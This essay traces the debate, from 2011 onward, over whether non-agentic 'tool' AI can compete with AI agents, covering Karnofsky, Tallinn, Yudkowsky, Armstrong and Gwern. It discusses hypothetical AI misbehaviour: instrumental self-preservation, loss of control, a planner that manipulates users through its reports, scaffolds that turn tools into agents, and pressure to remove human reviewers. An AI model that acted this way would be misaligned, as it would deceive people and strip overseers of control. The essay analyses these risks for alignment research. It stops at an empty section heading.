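# Whether non-agentic AI can compete with AI agents, and what that means for its use in alignment

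## Agents, tools and what it means for a design to compete

Non-agentic AI produces answers, predictions or designs without pursuing goals of its own. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, see it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which choose and carry out actions to reach a goal. The idea has gone by several names since at least 2011. For almost as long, critics have objected that agents will be able to do more, so companies and customers will prefer them, and the safer systems will exist alongside the dangerous ones instead of replacing them.

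A phone's route planner and a self-driving car illustrate most of the distinctions in this dispute. The route planner compares ways to the destination and displays them while the person drives. In the self-driving car, the passenger names an address, and the car chooses the route and drives there.

### Agents, tools, oracles and predictors

The route planner became the standard example of non-agentic AI early on. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to illustrate what he called a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely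 consequences of A and the other actions that scored well, while the agent executes A.

Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 70 minutes on the fifth, when it jams, while the back road always takes 40. The expected time on the motorway is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 minutes, so the motorway scores better. The planner and the car may run identical code up to this point, but the car then turns onto the motorway, while the planner only displays the two expected times. A driver using the planner who has a train to catch can still take the back road to avoid the risk of a 70-minute trip.

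*Tool AI* is a system that works out and displays options and leaves a person to decide and act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define *agents* as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an AI agent makes plans, adapts over many uncertain steps and does so "with little to no human oversight". That last condition would exclude a goal-seeking system that a person supervises closely.

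An *oracle* only answers questions. Asked how long the motorway takes on average, it replies "38 minutes". In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering. This definition limits what the AI can output but leaves open how it works inside. The *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, distinguishes oracles that have goals, such as giving the right answer, from question-answerers that only compute outputs from inputs. Karnofsky kept the word "tool" apart from "oracle" because he took the oracles in the literature to be goal-driven systems that people hoped to confine. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that question-answerers cannot be separated from systems with goals. As LessWrong summarises his argument, picking the correct belief out of many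 wrong ones is already a search with a goal, and extra computing power would serve that goal as well as any other.

A *predictor* takes in data and gives a probability distribution over what comes next. For example, it might give a 0.2 chance of a traffic jam on a motorway tomorrow. A language model that has learned only to continue text is a predictor of words. Scientist AI, the non-agentic design that Bengio and colleagues propose, would instead estimate how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops this idea further.

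### Three ingredients of dangerous agency

Alignment researchers worry about goal-seeking systems because some steps are useful for almost any goal. A car cannot reach Albany if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable system that ranked actions by how much they helped it arrive would favor those that kept it running. Bengio and colleagues call self-preservation an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with nearly every other goal, and they put control over the environment in the same class. The goal may also be badly stated. An instruction to arrive "as fast as possible" does not mention pedestrian safety, and a very capable car might clear its road by sending false accident reports to every other driver's map. The extreme case is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is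 extremely costly or impossible. This would require both the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use that capability, and experts disagree greatly about how likely it is.

Bengio and colleagues, building on work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark, break agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They hold that a system needs all three to pose these dangers, and that removing any one would deal with most loss-of-control risk.

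*Affordances* are the actions and channels of influence available to a system. The planner has a screen, while the car has steering, throttle and brakes. The paper's extreme case is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. Software rarely has so few affordances. Even a program without internet access can affect the operators who read its output, and an internet connection gives it far more ways to act, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

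*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system selects its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a broken symmetry, in which the system favours one state of the world over another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, favours winning over losing. An image classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, because the data determine its answers, but it would have one if its developers gave one class double weight.

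The form of a system's output is a poor guide to whether the system is goal-directed. For example, a traffic forecaster might send the probability of a jam on the motorway to every phone in the city. A high forecast sends drivers to the back road, which may prevent the jam. A forecaster that outputs 0.2 because the evidence supports 0.2 has no goal for the traffic, while one that outputs 0.6 because of where drivers will then go is goal-directed, even though both only output a probability.

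*Intelligence*, in this scheme, is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, including by reasoning with it. The self-driving car has a goal and strong affordances, but its intelligence is limited because its knowledge is mostly about roads. Bengio and colleagues allow that people might operate such narrow agents safely if the limits on their capabilities keep the risk small enough. They are concerned about general systems that have a great deal of all three.

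Each ingredient varies by degree, and so does agency. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) contrasts a chatbot that performs one bounded task with a system that carries out an entire literature review from a single request, including searching, filtering and summarising. *Active Inference* (2026) notes that people use scales like the SAE levels of driving automation as shorthand for agency.

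*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, the extent to which an agent operates without its user's involvement, from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Cruise control can hold a speed for hours without the driver's involvement, but it has hardly any choices to make. An assistant that plans a journey, compares trains and buys the tickets has far more agency, even if it stops for approval before every purchase. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or carry out each step before it takes effect, therefore reduces a system's autonomy but leaves any internal goal-directedness unchanged.

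### When the whole acts and no part has the goal

People rarely use an AI model by itself. The *Singapore Consensus* defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. Such a system can be an agent even if none of its components is an agent on its own.

A parcel company might use planning software that scores routes and displays the best one, as Karnofsky's tool does. An office rule requires vans to follow the top route, and the drivers follow the directions on the screen. Although the software does not aim to deliver parcels and the rule contains no knowledge of roads, the company as a whole observes traffic, selects actions and carries them out in order to make deliveries. The drivers supply the affordances that the software lacks, so if nobody checks the routes, they will carry out its errors.

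The company could also replace the drivers with code. A *scaffold* is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory or the means to act. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn their non-agentic design into an agent with a scaffold. The user would ask the model what an agent would do to reach some goal, have a program execute the answer, feed the resulting observations back in, and ask again. In the company's case, the code would send the planner's top route to a steering system and update the vehicle's position in the planner every second.

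"Non-agentic" may describe a model, a product built around the model, or the organisation that uses the product, and a safety argument about one does not necessarily apply to the others. Similarly, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports growing recognition that AI safety in general is at least as much a property of systems as of models.

### What a design can lose on

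A design has a *competitive disadvantage* if it is less capable than its rivals, costs more, is slower or appeals less to those who deploy it. Writers often say "uncompetitive" without specifying which of these they mean, and the differences matter for non-agentic AI.

Capability is the most familiar kind of competitiveness. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive to the extent that its ability at the relevant tasks compares well with that of competing systems. The result can depend on which task counts as relevant. The route planner may match the self-driving car at finding routes, but not at getting a tired person to the station, because that person would still have to drive.

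Cost covers both building a system and running it. The planner is much cheaper to build than the car, but every trip takes an hour of a driver's time, and a comparison that leaves out the driver makes the planner look cheaper than it is. On training costs, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the safer procedure without losing that lead. Delay can count as a cost too, though Kokotajlo treats it separately. In his scenario of very rapid AI self-improvement inside a single laboratory, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it finishes 100 days late.

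Whether a design can compete also depends on whether anyone would deploy it. Hubinger's test for a finished system is whether it would fill the economic niches that people want advanced AI to fill, which covers demand as well as ability. A passenger who wants to sleep on the way, for example, has no use for a better map. The more capable machine may also go unused, for instance if a city bans driverless cars or insurers refuse to cover them.

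The *alignment tax* is the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts by choosing the safer design. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. In the extreme case, the safe system is useless. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax*, Christiano's two responses are to find actors willing to pay the tax and to do research that lowers it. For a non-agentic design, the tax includes everything its users give up because the system does not act.

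Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He proposed measuring lost performance by how much more computing the safer model needs at the time of use to match the less safe one. If it must always generate two answers and keep the better one to match, the tax is 100%. Leike estimated that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safety restrictions than Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and saw less adoption, although he cautions that the products differed in other ways.

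The tax can also be negative. Human raters on average preferred answers from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those from the GPT-3 base model, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A large tax may also be bearable if a system does not have to win customers. Leike gives the example of AI that does alignment research. If that work would cost 1% of the budget for a new model before tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to 11% of that budget.

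### The argument from competition

The objection to non-agentic AI combines a claim about capability with a claim about deployment. Gwern Branwen defended the capability claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). As for deployment, Karnofsky was already hearing in 2012 that people would build agents in order to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. Bengio and colleagues, who favour the non-agentic path, themselves write that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for AI that is more agentic and more autonomous. With its steps written out, the argument runs:

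1. At comparable cost, agents are more capable than non-agentic systems at the tasks people most want done.
2. Developers and users choose the more capable system.
3. Therefore they will choose agents (from 1 and 2).
4. Therefore a safe non-agentic design will not displace agents, even if someone builds it and it works as intended (from 3).
5. The danger comes from the agents in use, and a design that does not displace them leaves it in place.
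6. Therefore a safe non-agentic design does not solve the problem (from 4 and 5).

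## 2011 to 2014: the proposal to build tools, and the first replies

Karnofsky came up with the tool proposal while deciding whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it. The institute hoped to develop a theory of *Friendly AI*, meaning AI whose goals fit human goals closely enough that people could let it act freely. Its supporters expected someone to eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more capable than humans at every relevant kind of thinking. They expected it to reshape the world to suit whatever goal it had. Karnofsky doubted that such a machine needed a goal.

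He put this to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, in a phone call in May 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published the call and the six weeks of emails that followed. Karnofsky asked why a computer that can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action couldn't report the results and do nothing else. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself could do damage, since a powerful enough machine might turn the planet into computing hardware to find or test the answer.

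Karnofsky answered by comparing prediction to arithmetic. Computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight by carrying out procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably. They did not have to rewrite their own code or seek more hardware. He thought that if researchers came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, they could build a machine that predicted far better than any human and still did nothing but calculate.

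### Display or execute

A few days later Karnofsky sent Tallinn a sketch of the program he had in mind, which he called the Google Maps AGI. Given a user's request, it would run like this:

1. Work out from the request how to score outcomes.
2. Take an action from a fixed list and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score that outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
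4. Repeat for every action on the list, then report the winner, with predictions that the user can explore.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step needed abilities beyond those of people and computers at the time. Tallinn replied that this was the step that worried him. He later wrote that they had assumed a system as capable as an AGI, which let them hide every problem in the prediction step. Karnofsky pictured something more modest, a copy of the human method of prediction running on better hardware. People can predict what an action would do without performing it, and he saw no reason why a computer could not.

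On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky published a shorter form of the proposal, in which the program calculates which action scores best and then either displays it or executes it. He thought programmers could choose "display" whenever the calculation was a separate step in the code, as it was in nearly all the software he knew. IBM's Watson, for instance, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by speaking its answers, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system must consider and score its options before it acts on one. If so, programmers could always stop the program before it acted.

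Karnofsky argued that the version that displays its results also had no reason to deceive anyone. Its first step finds the action that would maximise some quantity, and its second step describes that action, but neither step tells the program to make the quantity large. He allowed that some routes to AGI might not offer a choice between the two versions, such as an emulation of a human brain whose workings nobody could inspect, but pointed out that nobody could install a Friendly goal in such a system either.

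Supporters of the institute had told Karnofsky that a machine powerful enough to matter would have to improve itself, and would become an agent in the process. He replied that the improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool. Others worried that scoring options well would require the machine to collect data itself. He answered that it could work from the data it had and request more, explaining why it would help. Developers could then stop reviewing each kind of request once that kind had proved reliable.

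### Using a tool to design a safe agent

Karnofsky did not expect tools to replace agents permanently. His post contains an early version of the argument for non-agentic AI as a stop-gap, which later plans developed. He wrote that a generally intelligent tool could help so much with the problem of Friendly AI that it would make all earlier work on the subject moot. Researchers could inspect its reasoning and predictions, and use it to test a goal before giving that goal to an agent. In his emails to Tallinn, he had already suggested a narrower version, a "philosopher AI" that surpassed humans at philosophy and could do nothing else.

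In the institute's main reply, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) responded to this and to the rest of the proposal. He argued that a philosopher AI is as hard to build as Friendly AI, because anyone who had one could ask it which AI to build. Programmers can write a chess program that finds moves they would never have found, because they understand exactly what the program has to do to win. Nobody has a comparable understanding of what makes an answer in ethics or decision theory correct.

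This is a reason not to rely on a machine for the final answer. Karnofsky's experiments required less of the tool, and he described them in a comment under Yudkowsky's reply. He supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The program would compute a plan and print it in readable form. People would question the program about the plan's effects and adjust the goal until the plan looked safe, then carry it out by other means. After enough successful rounds, they might automate more of the process.

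Yudkowsky thought the scheme already failed at computing the plan. AIXI predicts its future sensory inputs by combining an enormous range of possible programs, and nobody can say what the representations inside those programs stand for. Its goal can refer only to its inputs, so a user could not ask it for something in the outside world. He added that printing the plan in readable form would also be impossible, partly because AIXI's plans are bare output signals. Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI because its definition was precise, and that he did not consider it a promising design. His experiments still depended on people understanding what they were shown, and most of the safety objections were about this.

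### Whether the planning is already dangerous

The program in Karnofsky's emails checks every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route, and that harder problems require far more ingenuity. His example was Rubik's Cube, where any given solution is easy to verify. He wrote that it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that did better than humanity on problems like this would have to do original research and write new programs. On this view, the planner uses the worrying abilities during the first step, before anyone decides whether to display the plan or execute it.

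Another difficulty is that users may not understand the plans displayed to them. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might likewise propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. The developers could require plans that people understand, but then the machine would have to model its users and choose explanations by how they affect those users. Yudkowsky borrowed a LessWrong commenter's example of what might follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

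That example also appears in the discussion thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, where readers disagreed about whether a tool would do this. One expected developers to separate choosing an answer from choosing how to present it, so that the manipulation would occur only if somebody programmed it. Another replied that a general predictor might take its own answers into account by default, because they are part of the world it predicts.

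In a hypothetical example, Plan A would save 100 lives, but its description alarms people, and they adopt it one time in ten. Plan B would save 60 lives, and they adopt it nine times in ten. A program that scores each plan by what would happen if people carried it out ranks A higher, by 100 lives to 60. A program that scores each *report* by what would happen after people read it ranks B higher, with 0.9 × 60 = 54 expected lives saved against 0.1 × 100 = 10. Only the second program can raise its scores by making its descriptions more persuasive.

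Stuart Armstrong's first reply, *Tools versus agents* (2012), assumed something like the second program. Armstrong gave the example of a plan to kill people one at a time. People would stop after the first few deaths, so the plan would fail and would not rank highly. The top-ranked plans would be ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Since real plans would be long lists of obscure steps, people would have to judge them by their summaries, and Armstrong concluded that writing a good standard for summaries was nearly the whole problem. A commenter objected that a tool only reports which plans score highest and does not try to produce whatever report leads to the highest score. Another answered that this difference disappears if the score depends on how the operators react to the plan. The score would depend on their reaction for many important plans, because those plans work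 only if people cooperate.

Armstrong preferred oracles to tools, although he did not consider oracles safe. *Thinking inside the box*, his paper with Sandberg and Bostrom, examines various methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties with them. Karnofsky had distinguished his tools from such oracles, but one older worry about oracles also applies to tools. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had asked whether a machine that answers a question would also warn people about consequences they would care about. His reply to Karnofsky gives the example of a machine that offers to free up a large amount of computer storage without mentioning that the plan would erase everyone's music.

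Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also separates oracles from genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and from sovereigns, which pursue open-ended goals without waiting for commands. Bostrom largely sided with Yudkowsky on tools, arguing that a strong enough search for solutions can behave much as if it had a goal. In one of his examples, an evolutionary search for a circuit that would oscillate produced a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. He was more hopeful about questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, because people could put those even to an oracle they did not trust.

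Karnofsky answered these objections by pointing to the record of ordinary software. Google Maps does not reason as he does, and he could not understand its raw calculations, but its developers had built a map that lets him understand and correct its suggestions. Yudkowsky countered with the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 different algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways to find out, but neither man had evidence. On balance, the safety replies show that a display is only as safe as the method that chooses what to put on it. They do not show that every useful tool would choose badly, and Yudkowsky said he did not mean to deny that tools and agents could differ at all in safety.

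### Turning a tool into an agent

In his best-known objection, Tallinn granted that the tool is harmless by itself, but he wrote to Karnofsky that connecting a trivial "master" program to it would be enough to cause a disaster. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the tool about which data to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen as much as possible, then sends that data. Another could query the tool for improvements to its own code and install them. Both programs are simple cases of what developers now call a scaffold.

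Karnofsky's case for tools makes this objection hard to answer. It assumes that planning is separate from execution, so that programmers could replace "execute the plan" with "display the plan". A participant in the discussion thread noted that the replacement also works in reverse, so the easier it is to turn an agent into a tool, the easier it is to turn it back.

When Tallinn asked whether the conversion would be rather trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." He thought a program that could only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded person with a body, though it would probably find ways around that. He placed more weight on the owner's motives. Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, and he called connecting them "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". An unscrupulous owner could ask the tool how to take over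 the world and follow the instructions. Karnofsky considered this the greater danger, and he did not see how a theory of Friendly AI would help, since such an owner would not want to use it.

Tallinn's argument depends on someone outside the system deciding to connect the loop. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, gave a reason why the tool's own output might lead people to do so. Suppose the tool has to find the best plan for some goal, using only the resources its owner has, such as energy, money and influence. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most valuable of all. So for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this indirectly, by calling for the software to be copied into another machine, or for people to consult the tool so often that they ended up following its advice everywhere.

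A commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite task and stop will not create an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. He was confident that his conclusion held in a toy example, but said that working out how far it applied to the real world would be a much longer project.

Armstrong's argument depends on the claim that agents are more capable than tools. If the tool would achieve no more by acting than its owner could achieve by following its advice, turning it into an agent gains nothing, and that plan does not rank first. If it would achieve more, the owner can still forbid plans that use the tool as an agent, but has to accept the next-best plan. The difference in what the two plans achieve is an alignment tax, which a rival who allows the better plan avoids.

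### A taxi or a map

While Tallinn, Yudkowsky and Armstrong mostly argued about whether tools would be safe, commenters raised a simpler objection, that people would want agents. One compared looking up the route to the airport on Google Maps with asking a taxi driver to go there. The commenter reasoned that agents are more useful in many such cases, so somebody will build them. Another reader, commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of Karnofsky's critique, listed autopilots, guided missiles, pacemakers and trading algorithms as cases in which people had already handed control to machines because they were faster or more capable. A third added that the technology for a general tool would also make a general agent possible, and that demand for agents would be no lower than before.

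In his emails, Karnofsky had argued the opposite, that nearly all software made suggestions to people because such software was the most useful and the safest. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was noticing only the software that people see. A computer reallocates memory without asking its user, and a car changes its fuel mix without asking the driver. Factory robots move parts themselves instead of suggesting movements to a worker. Yudkowsky argued that human advice usually costs too much or adds too little to be worth the wait. He also observed that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in better maps.

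These examples support the claim about demand, but they are weaker evidence about very powerful systems. A fuel controller has one narrow job, and its makers can test it thousands of times before they sell it. Karnofsky expected people to connect software to the world only once they were very confident that it was safe, and the fuel controller fits that pattern quite well. Commenters who discussed share trading found that automated traders had taken over wherever milliseconds counted, while people advised by software still made money at slower speeds.

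Tallinn had asked about competition between developers as early as May 2011. He suggested that if several groups each had a powerful tool, they would be under enormous pressure to improve its predictions and sabotage one another. They would also be under pressure to reduce the time it spent waiting for a human, which amounts to removing the person from the loop. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of such a tool would probably win with it before any rival could catch up. His answer assumes that a tool with a person carrying out its advice is already fast and capable enough to defeat everyone else, which someone who believes agents have an advantage would deny.

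Karnofsky's 2012 answer to the argument that teams would race to build agents did not rebut the competition claim either. He replied that programmers in that much of a hurry would also ignore any theory of Friendly AI, since using it would slow them down. He said the world would need security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair objection to the Singularity Institute's plan, but in making it Karnofsky conceded that safe tools would not be enough by themselves.

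By the end of their emails, Tallinn had summarized Karnofsky's position as three claims: the first AGI would be a tool, its calculations would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. He understood Karnofsky to believe there was at least a 99% chance that all three were true. Each claim would need a probability of about 99.7%, given the ones before it, if all three were equally likely. Tallinn put the combined chance below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said Tallinn's summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought they disagreed more about how people would use such a machine than about computer science.

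Hardly anyone in these exchanges explained why an agent should be more capable. Armstrong wrote one sentence about it in 2012, saying that an agent would be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments. Gwern Branwen developed that claim into a full argument in 2016.

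## 2016: Gwern's argument that agents win at acting and at thinking

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, genetics and statistics, published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016. The slogan in the title was in use by that summer, when Gwern used it in a newsletter issue, *August 2016 News*, to comment on an article about killer robots. Gwern kept revising the essay for years, so some of its evidence is newer than its argument. The current version mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and much of the research it cites appeared after 2016.

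In Armstrong's similarly titled *Tools want to become agents*, from two years earlier, the tool's own best plan is to have its owner turn it into an agent. Gwern argues instead that developers and users will choose agents because agents perform better in two ways. Agents act without waiting for a person, which makes them faster and cheaper. They also learn and reason better, because deciding what to compute and what to study is itself a kind of action. If agents were only faster and cheaper, people might keep tools for work in which speed matters little, such as advice on which drug to test. If agents also learn and reason better, they would give better advice too.

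### The cost of waiting for a person

In Karnofsky's scheme, the machine works out what to do and a person decides whether to do it. Gwern explains what this costs with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole process speeds up when only one part of it does. Suppose each round of work takes one unit of time, of which a human reviewer uses a share h and the machine uses the remaining 1 − h. If engineers make the machine s times as fast, its part shrinks to (1 − h)/s, but the reviewer still needs h. The round now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so

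speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However fast the machine becomes, the round still takes longer than h, so the speed-up stays below 1/h. A reviewer who accounts for half the time (h = 0.5) keeps the process below twice its original speed forever. With h = 0.1 the ceiling is 10, and the process approaches it like this:

| Machine's speed-up (s) | Speed-up of the whole process | Reviewer's share of the time | Further speed-up from removing the reviewer |
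|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 12 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 112 times |

The last column matters most for the competition argument. At the start, removing the reviewer makes the process about 11% faster, which may not be worth the risk to the owner. Once the machine is 100 times as fast, removing the reviewer makes the process 12 times as fast. Gwern infers that an owner may eventually replace the reviewer even with an AI that is worse in many respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

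Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's decisions, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed, and rivals without an overseer will beat it. A firm in this business therefore cannot keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. Gwern finds it unsurprising that people at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, could not intervene in time when its software malfunctioned in 2012 and lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

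The formula describes a single chain of steps, each of which has to wait for approval, but many kinds of work can be done in parallel. A hospital with ten times as many scans can hire ten times as many radiologists and keep up, even though each scan takes as long as before. The limit is then how many radiologists the hospital can afford to pay, rather than how fast each one works. An owner can also reduce h without removing any reviewers, for instance by having them approve a whole plan at once, or by letting a trading program trade a few shares freely up to a fixed sum. Such a program is still an agent, but it has few affordances. Amdahl's law is an argument against approving every step, and it leaves room for many weaker forms of control.

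Hiring more reviewers works only if there are enough people to hire. According to Gwern, the US Air Force had great difficulty recruiting and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that the pressure of operations was leading these pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny. The Pentagon had promised always to keep a human in the decision loop, but by 2019, Gwern writes, its papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only after the fact.

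Advanced chess, in which a human and a chess program play as a team, is Gwern's most detailed case. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. During the late 1990s and early 2000s, humans left most of the play to the programs but still won games by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because their program could exploit an opposing human's error, such as a slip of the mouse. The human's remaining job was largely to prepare openings before the game.

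This is good evidence that a helpful reviewer can become a harmful one within about a decade, although chess is unusually favourable to machines. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, the rules never change, and a developer can test a program over millions of games. By contrast, a doctor who reviews a treatment plan knows what the patient would put up with, which may not be in the data.

Gwern adds that reviewers lose the skill to review. Drivers who always follow their satnav stop noticing when it is wrong, and people who trust a tool check its answers less but still act on them. Gwern suggests that human pilots may no longer make flights safer on balance, since most accidents now come from human error. In a later footnote, he reports a similar problem at OpenAI, where the people who rated answers from GPT-3 and GPT-4 easily fell for fluent but wrong text. A person who approves everything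 provides no protection, so this weakens the safety case for tools as well as the economic case.

### What users are paying for

Gwern argues that even a tool with an operator who acted instantly might lose to an agent, because people want results rather than information about how to get them. An investor would much rather have "a money pump spitting cash at us" than good advice on which stock to hold for the next few microseconds.

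YouTube, for example, used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then adopted REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that also considers what happens after the recommendation. The work's lead author said in a 2019 talk that this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. She said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state", while a predictive model would keep recommending what was familiar.

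In the terms of this dispute, YouTube replaced a predictor with a goal-directed system, which selects videos based on what viewers will do next as a result. Both versions could only show a list of videos on a screen. The case supports Gwern's argument about demand more directly than the trading example does, because the gain came from giving the system a goal rather than from removing a slow human. It is also an early example of what critics of tool AI had feared, a system that chooses what to display for its effect on the people who see it.

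Gwern acknowledges that regulation, unusual local conditions and fear of very bad outcomes may slow or stop the adoption of agents. For example, a hacker who took over a fleet of drones could do far more harm than one faulty drone. But Gwern expects the pressure to adopt agents to persist, so people will choose them unless they are considerably worse than tools.

### Choosing which data to learn from

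Gwern's claim about thinking is more original, and its simplest illustration comes from statistics. Suppose a new glaze always melts above some unknown setting on a kiln's dial, marked from 0 to 1, and never melts below it. A potter wants to find that threshold to within 0.001, and each firing tests one setting.

If the potter picks settings at random, n firings will lie about 1/n apart on average, so it takes about 1,000 firings to reach this precision. A potter who chooses each setting based on the last result needs far fewer. The first firing is at 0.5. If the glaze melts, the threshold must be lower, so the next firing is at 0.25. Otherwise it is at 0.75. Each firing halves the remaining range, so after 10 firings it is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, just under 0.001. For ten times the precision, the random method needs about 10,000 firings and the halving method needs 14. In general, choosing each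 setting based on the last result reduces the number of labels needed for an error of at most ε from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε).

Researchers call this *active learning*, in which the learner chooses the data that would teach it most. *Visualizing Active Learning Sample-Efficiency*, on Gwern's site, illustrates it with the same kind of search. The essay presents the saving as a result for a toy problem, and the size of the saving in practice depends largely on noise.

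Some noise does little harm to the search. If 10% of firings give the wrong result at every setting, the potter can test each setting seven times and take the majority result, which will be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. A ten-round search then takes 70 firings and ends in the right place about 97% of the time. This is an example of what statisticians call Massart noise, in which every label is clearly more likely to be right than wrong. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) lists it among the cases in which active learning keeps its exponential advantage.

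The advantage disappears when results near the threshold resemble a coin toss. Suppose the glaze melts 50.1% of the time just above the threshold and 49.9% of the time just below it. The potter needs on the order of 1/0.001² = 1,000,000 firings to tell these rates apart, however carefully they choose the settings. *Interactive Machine Learning* credits the general result to Kääriäinen, who proved in 2006 that active learners can need on the order of 1/ε² labels. Even under a milder assumption, that labels become steadily more reliable with distance from the threshold, active learning does not achieve the exponential gain in general. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes another consequence of Kääriäinen's work. If only the overall noise rate is known, the guaranteed saving is at most a constant factor, such as needing half as many labels.

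*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives a way to estimate when noise starts to dominate. Its bounds on the number of labels include a term that grows as (ν/ε)², where ν is the noise rate and ε is the extra error that the learner will tolerate. If both are 0.1%, (ν/ε)² is 1 and noise adds little to the number of labels. If the noise rate is 10% and ε is still 0.1%, it is 10,000. The potter with 10% noise needed only 70 firings because the errors were spread evenly over the dial, whereas this bound also covers errors that cluster around the threshold.

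A learner can recover the exponential saving if it is allowed to decline to answer. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy showed this in 2021, and *Interactive Machine Learning* adds an algorithm that does it with a practical amount of computing. The potter would report that the glaze melts above 0.62, does not melt below 0.58, and is unpredictable in between. That is good enough unless the potter needs a setting in that range.

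Gwern cites several other results in which adaptive methods beat fixed ones. A medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Experimenters who put more of their sample where estimating turns out to be harder than expected can sometimes reduce the variance by 50% or more. Customers who join the shorter of two random queues have a much lower maximum wait than customers who join one at random, though having a third or fourth queue to choose from adds little. Most of these gains are much smaller than the gain in the threshold example, and their sizes vary too much to give a forecaster a single figure for AI in general.

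### Where a network can act

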